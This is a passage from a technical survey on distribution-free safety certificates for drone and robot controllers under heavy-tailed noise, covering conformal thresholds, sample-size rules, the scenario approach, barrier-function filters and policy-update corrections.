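For $\alpha = 1\%$, fewer than 99 runs therefore give a threshold that is valid but useless.

The 1% is an average over both calibration sets and new runs. If the threshold is the largest of 99 scores, a new run exceeds it with probability above 1% for about 37% of calibration sets. A designer who wants 95% confidence that new runs will exceed the particular threshold obtained at most 1% of the time needs 299 calibration runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes independent scores from one distribution for this stronger guarantee, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

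### One score per step or one per run

Suppose a 1,000-step run is allowed a 1% probability of failure. The designer can divide that 1% equally among the steps, which allows each one 0.001%, or give each whole run a single score.

| | Gusts scored one by one | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk allowed per score | 0.001% | 1% |
| Fewest scores for a finite threshold | 99,999 | 99 |
| Fewest scores for 95% confidence | about 300,000 | 299 |

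Scoring whole runs reduces the data needed by less than it seems, because 99 runs contain 99,000 steps. Whole-run scores are most useful when the steps depend on one another. If strong gusts come in clusters, ten dangerous steps in the same storm count as one failed run, whereas all ten count against the step-by-step budget. Mestres and colleagues say their step-by-step filters are conservative partly because the filters lack information about whole trajectories. However, whole-run scores describe only the controller that produced them, while gust samples remain valid for a new controller if it does not affect the gusts.

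The tail affects the size of the threshold but not its validity. If the controller steers to the centre at every step, the drone's position equals the gust, and both methods set the threshold near the largest of about 100,000 gusts. For unit-variance gusts, this is typically 4.5 if they are Gaussian, just inside corridor walls at 5. If they follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, it is typically 39 and can easily be anywhere from 24 to 94, which is too large to certify that the drone stays between the walls.

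### How many clean trials are enough

When each trial simply succeeds or fails, the calculation is shorter. If the true failure probability is $\varepsilon$ or more, $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

At 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure certify a failure probability below 1%, and 2,995 certify one below 0.1%. Certifying one in a million takes about 3 million trials, or 347 days of flying if each trial is a ten-second flight. With one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. The designer must fix the number of trials in advance rather than stop when the results look good.

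Assuming a shape for the tail would greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If the gusts are known to be Gaussian with mean zero, 1,000 samples are usually enough to estimate their standard deviation to within 5%, and the designer can extrapolate from that to the one-in-a-million level. But, as with the planners' margins, the extrapolated value would be far too small if the gusts followed the Student-t distribution.

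### The scenario approach

The scenario approach extends the ranking argument to decisions with several adjustable numbers. The designer draws $m$ disturbances and, among the decisions that are safe against all of them, chooses the one with the best objective value.

For example, suppose the designer wants the narrowest interval that contains $m$ sampled gusts. Only the smallest and largest gusts determine its two adjustable ends. A new gust falls outside the interval only if it is one of the two extremes among all $m+1$ gusts, which has probability $2/(m+1)$.

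More generally, in a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers, at most $d$ samples determine the solution. The probability that a new disturbance violates the solution is then at most $d/(m+1)$ on average. The probability that the sample gives a solution whose violation rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{m}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}$$

With $d = 1$ this is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the rule for trials with no failures. Certifying a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 samples with one adjustable parameter and about 1,570 with ten.

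A designer may also discard $r$ awkward samples by a fixed procedure, which raises the average bound to $(r+d)/(m+1)$. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that choosing a conformal threshold is a scenario problem of this kind with $d=1$, since the threshold is a single number. Taking the tenth-largest of 1,000 scores as the threshold discards the nine largest, so the bound is $(9+1)/1{,}001$, just under 1%.

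The bound is poorly suited to training a whole neural network. With a million weights, $d/(m+1)$ falls to 1% only after 100 million samples, and the training problem is also not convex. Researchers therefore apply the method to small parts of a controller. The certificate by Wu, Ong and Xue, for instance, uses it to fit the coefficients of a polynomial.

### Barrier functions made of flat pieces

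Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, build a filter that needs only quantiles of the noise. Their barrier function consists of flat pieces, one for each wall or face of an obstacle. In a corridor with walls 0.5 metres from the centre, it is the distance to the nearer wall:

$$h(y) = \min\{0.5 - y,\ 0.5 + y\}$$

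The robot's next distance from each wall is then the planned distance plus noise that does not depend on the action. Of the actions that keep the planned distance from each wall above a quantile of the noise towards that wall, the filter picks the one closest to the learner's proposal. With the quadratic function that Mestres and colleagues used, the effect of noise depends on the robot's position, so their conformal filter must recompute the quantile for every action it evaluates.

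If the noise distribution is unknown, Teuwen and colleagues replace the quantile with a sampled noise value, ranked far enough into the tail that, with the chosen confidence, it is at least as cautious as the true quantile. The minimum sample size is the same as in the rule for clean trials.

They tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot for 20 steps. The sideways noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, and a rule designed to steer towards a wall replaced the learner. The filters used only samples of the noise. The table shows how often the robot left the corridor in 500 runs, for certificates with 80% confidence.

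| Permitted risk over 20 steps | Noise samples | Flat pieces | Conformal filter of Mestres and colleagues | Their scenario filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 254 | 43.6% | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 2,580 | 20.6% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 108,430 | 3.8% | too slow to finish | 0% |

Every completed test met its limit. The filter with flat pieces used more of the permitted risk than the others did, but still less than half, largely because it divides that risk equally between the two walls while the robot was heading for only one. In the last row, it took 1.3 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 390 milliseconds for the scenario filter and about half an hour for the conformal one.

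The table uses sample sizes at which all three methods could run. By the paper's formula, the filter with flat pieces could have certified the 10% limit from only 876 samples, though with a wider margin.

Teuwen and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations with Laplace noise and 2,000 with Student-t noise with 8 degrees of freedom. As the sample grew, the exit rate rose towards the permitted 10%, and it came slightly closer with the Student-t noise, which has heavier tails. These are mild tests of a method for arbitrary distributions, because Laplace tails fall exponentially and the Student-t distribution has a tail index of 8, so its first seven moments are finite.

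With a tail index of 3 and the same standard deviation, the certificate would still be valid, but its guarantee would be weaker. The walls are 16.7 standard deviations from the centre, and the probability of noise at least that large would be about 0.009% per step. Even a controller that returned to the centre at every step would leave the corridor in about 0.18% of 20-step runs, so no action would meet a limit of 0.1%.

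### A filter that tests its own backup plan

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* describes a filter that certifies whole simulated trajectories. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, combine a fast policy that may be unsafe with a backup policy that can bring the system to a safe set and keep it there with high probability. At each step the filter works as follows:

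1. It considers up to $M$ moments at which to switch from the fast policy to the backup.
2. For each moment, it simulates $N$ trajectories with random noise and counts the failures.
3. It turns each count into an upper confidence limit on the probability of failure, with an allowance for testing $M$ candidates at once.
4. It chooses the latest moment whose limit is low enough, or keeps the previous plan if none qualifies.

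The simulated noise may differ from the real noise. The proof assumes that real noise sequences can be paired with simulated ones so that no pair is more than a known distance $\beta$ apart. If a unit change in the noise changes the safety margin by at most $L$, every real failure is paired with a simulated trajectory whose margin is at most $L\beta$. The filter therefore counts any simulated trajectory with a margin of $L\beta$ or less as a failure.

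This assumption about $\beta$ restricts the tail severely. If the simulator draws noise from a finite data set, real noise can exceed the simulator's largest value by at most $\beta$, so it must be bounded. If the simulator uses Gaussian noise, the real tail can be at most a Gaussian tail shifted outwards by $\beta$, which rules out the Student-t distribution for every finite $\beta$. "Arbitrary" in the title therefore refers to the shape of the noise and how it enters the system, but the tail must still be close to the simulator's. The experiments stayed within this limit by using clipped noise or noise drawn from finite data sets.

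In the first set of experiments, a simulated vehicle that could not stop had to pass two obstacles. With $N = 1{,}000$, $M = 50$ and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the vehicle stayed safe from 24 of 25 random starts. With four other methods, it stayed safe from between one and seven, although for two of them, failing to find any action also counted as unsafe.

The filter also helped on two more complex systems, with 50 runs each:

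| System | Simulated trajectories per candidate | Permitted failure | Safe without filter | Safe with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 car, half a lap | 1,000 | 10% | 76% | 92% |
| F-16 in a canyon | 256 | 5% | 40% | 88% |

The car's average speed fell by under 2% and the jet's by 3%. But both systems used hand-designed backup policies that had not been verified, so the guarantee covers only the simulated horizon, which was half a second for the car and 3.3 seconds for the jet.

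The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. Cherenson and colleagues note that uncertainty builds up as the filter renews its plan, and the effect can be large. In their results for the vehicle, only 3 of 25 runs were safe when the permitted failure probability was 50%. The filter can take the permitted risk at one step and, if the vehicle survives, take it again at the next. Reducing the permitted risk over time would give a guarantee for the whole run, but the filter would switch to the backup more often.

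### Intervals in place of a noise model

Samples can also supply the transition probabilities for a planning model. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space into regions and defines each action by its target point. The next state is that point plus noise, so one set of $N$ noise samples, shifted to each target point, works for every action.

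For each action and region, the method counts how many shifted samples land in the region and uses the scenario approach to turn the count into an interval for the probability of landing there. The result is a robust Markov decision process like the one behind the robust shields described earlier. If all the intervals are correct, the guarantee can extend over unlimited time without weakening, because the same intervals apply at every step.

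The main example is a drone that must reach a goal within 64 steps in turbulent, non-Gaussian wind. The model had 25,515 regions and up to 24 million transitions. With 3,200 or more samples, the guaranteed probability of success was at least 75%. The interval model's guarantees held in 10,000 simulated flights, but a model that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave a probability of success higher than the drone achieved. The controller took a short, narrow passage in light turbulence and a longer, safer route in strong turbulence.

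In a second example, a satellite had to dock while avoiding another satellite. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 56%, and simulated runs succeeded 74% of the time. For 95% confidence that all the intervals were correct, each one had to have less than an eight-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. This is feasible because the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks.

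Badings and colleagues assume that any region no sample reached has probability zero. At the confidence level of the satellite example, the region's probability could be as high as about 0.85% even if none of 3,200 samples reached it. If the region contains an obstacle, the assumption leaves out the rare event that matters for safety. The method also requires known linear dynamics and noise that is independent from step to step.

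### What "no assumption" leaves in

All these certificates remove or reduce the assumption about the shape of the tail, but they need other assumptions. The most important is that the calibration data resemble the future. At 100 steps a second, a drone can record 3 million steps in just over eight hours. If the weather stays the same for a whole day and one day in 50 is stormy, there is a 98% chance that those steps include no storm. They amount to a single observation of the weather, so the rule for clean trials doesn't bound the risk in storms.

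Choosing a policy by its test results can also invalidate a certificate. Suppose a designer trains 1,000 policies that each fail in 2% of runs, and tests each on 299 new runs. For a single policy chosen in advance, 299 runs without a failure would certify a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But about two of the 1,000 policies will pass this test by luck. The designer can fix this by testing the chosen policy again on fresh runs, or by dividing the 5% chance of error among the 1,000 candidates, which raises the requirement to 986 runs each.

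Policy updates are a problem here, as they are for fitted tails. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy may not hold for the next. Recalibrating after every update restores the guarantee but requires running the new policy before anyone knows it is safe.

One alternative is to allow for the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language model training, proves that coverage falls by at most this distance. If the certified risk is 1% and the distance is 2%, the new certified risk is 3%. This is far too loose for very small risks, because a distance of only 0.1% raises a certified risk of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

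Another approach raises the threshold by the most that a policy update can increase the score. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) sets this amount to a sensitivity constant times the largest change in the policy. For example, the drone on a spring returns a fifth of the way to the centre at each step. If the new policy's corrections never differ from the old ones by more than 0.1 under the same gusts, the positions never differ by more than $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$, however large the gusts are. A threshold of 4.2 becomes 4.7, which is still inside the walls, but a second update of the same size would raise it to 5.2, which is outside them.

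This works with fat tails because the gusts cancel in the difference between the two paths. If a gust's effect depended on the action, as it might if the drone could tilt, a larger gust could produce a larger difference and no fixed increase would be enough. The designer also has to know the sensitivity constant, which again requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the change in the policy instead. It starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action, which is the same kind of limit as the Rényi divergence of infinite order. If the safe policy breaks a rule in 1% of cases and the cap is 3, the new policy breaks it in at most 3%. The actual figure may be lower, so the method reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the risk at each cap. It searches upward from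 the lowest cap and keeps the highest one for which the estimated risk is acceptable at that cap and every lower one.

The guarantee holds even though the method uses the calibration data to choose the policy. Prinster and colleagues explain that this dependence makes ordinary conformal guarantees fail. They tested the method on answering medical questions, choosing data for learning and designing biological molecules. In molecule design, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the results, because the method wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

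The method needs a safe policy to start from, an environment that does not change, and losses with a known maximum. It is also harder to apply to long runs. If the new policy can make each action up to 1.1 times as likely as the safe policy does, it can make a sequence of 100 actions almost 14,000 times as likely, and data from the safe policy are then of little use for predicting the new policy's runs.

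None of these fixes limits how bad a failure can be. If the threshold is 4.2, a run beyond it might reach 4.3 or 4,000, and the calibration scores would look the same either way. More runs usually raise the threshold, but after $n$ runs, on average $1/(n+1)$ of future runs will still exceed the largest score.
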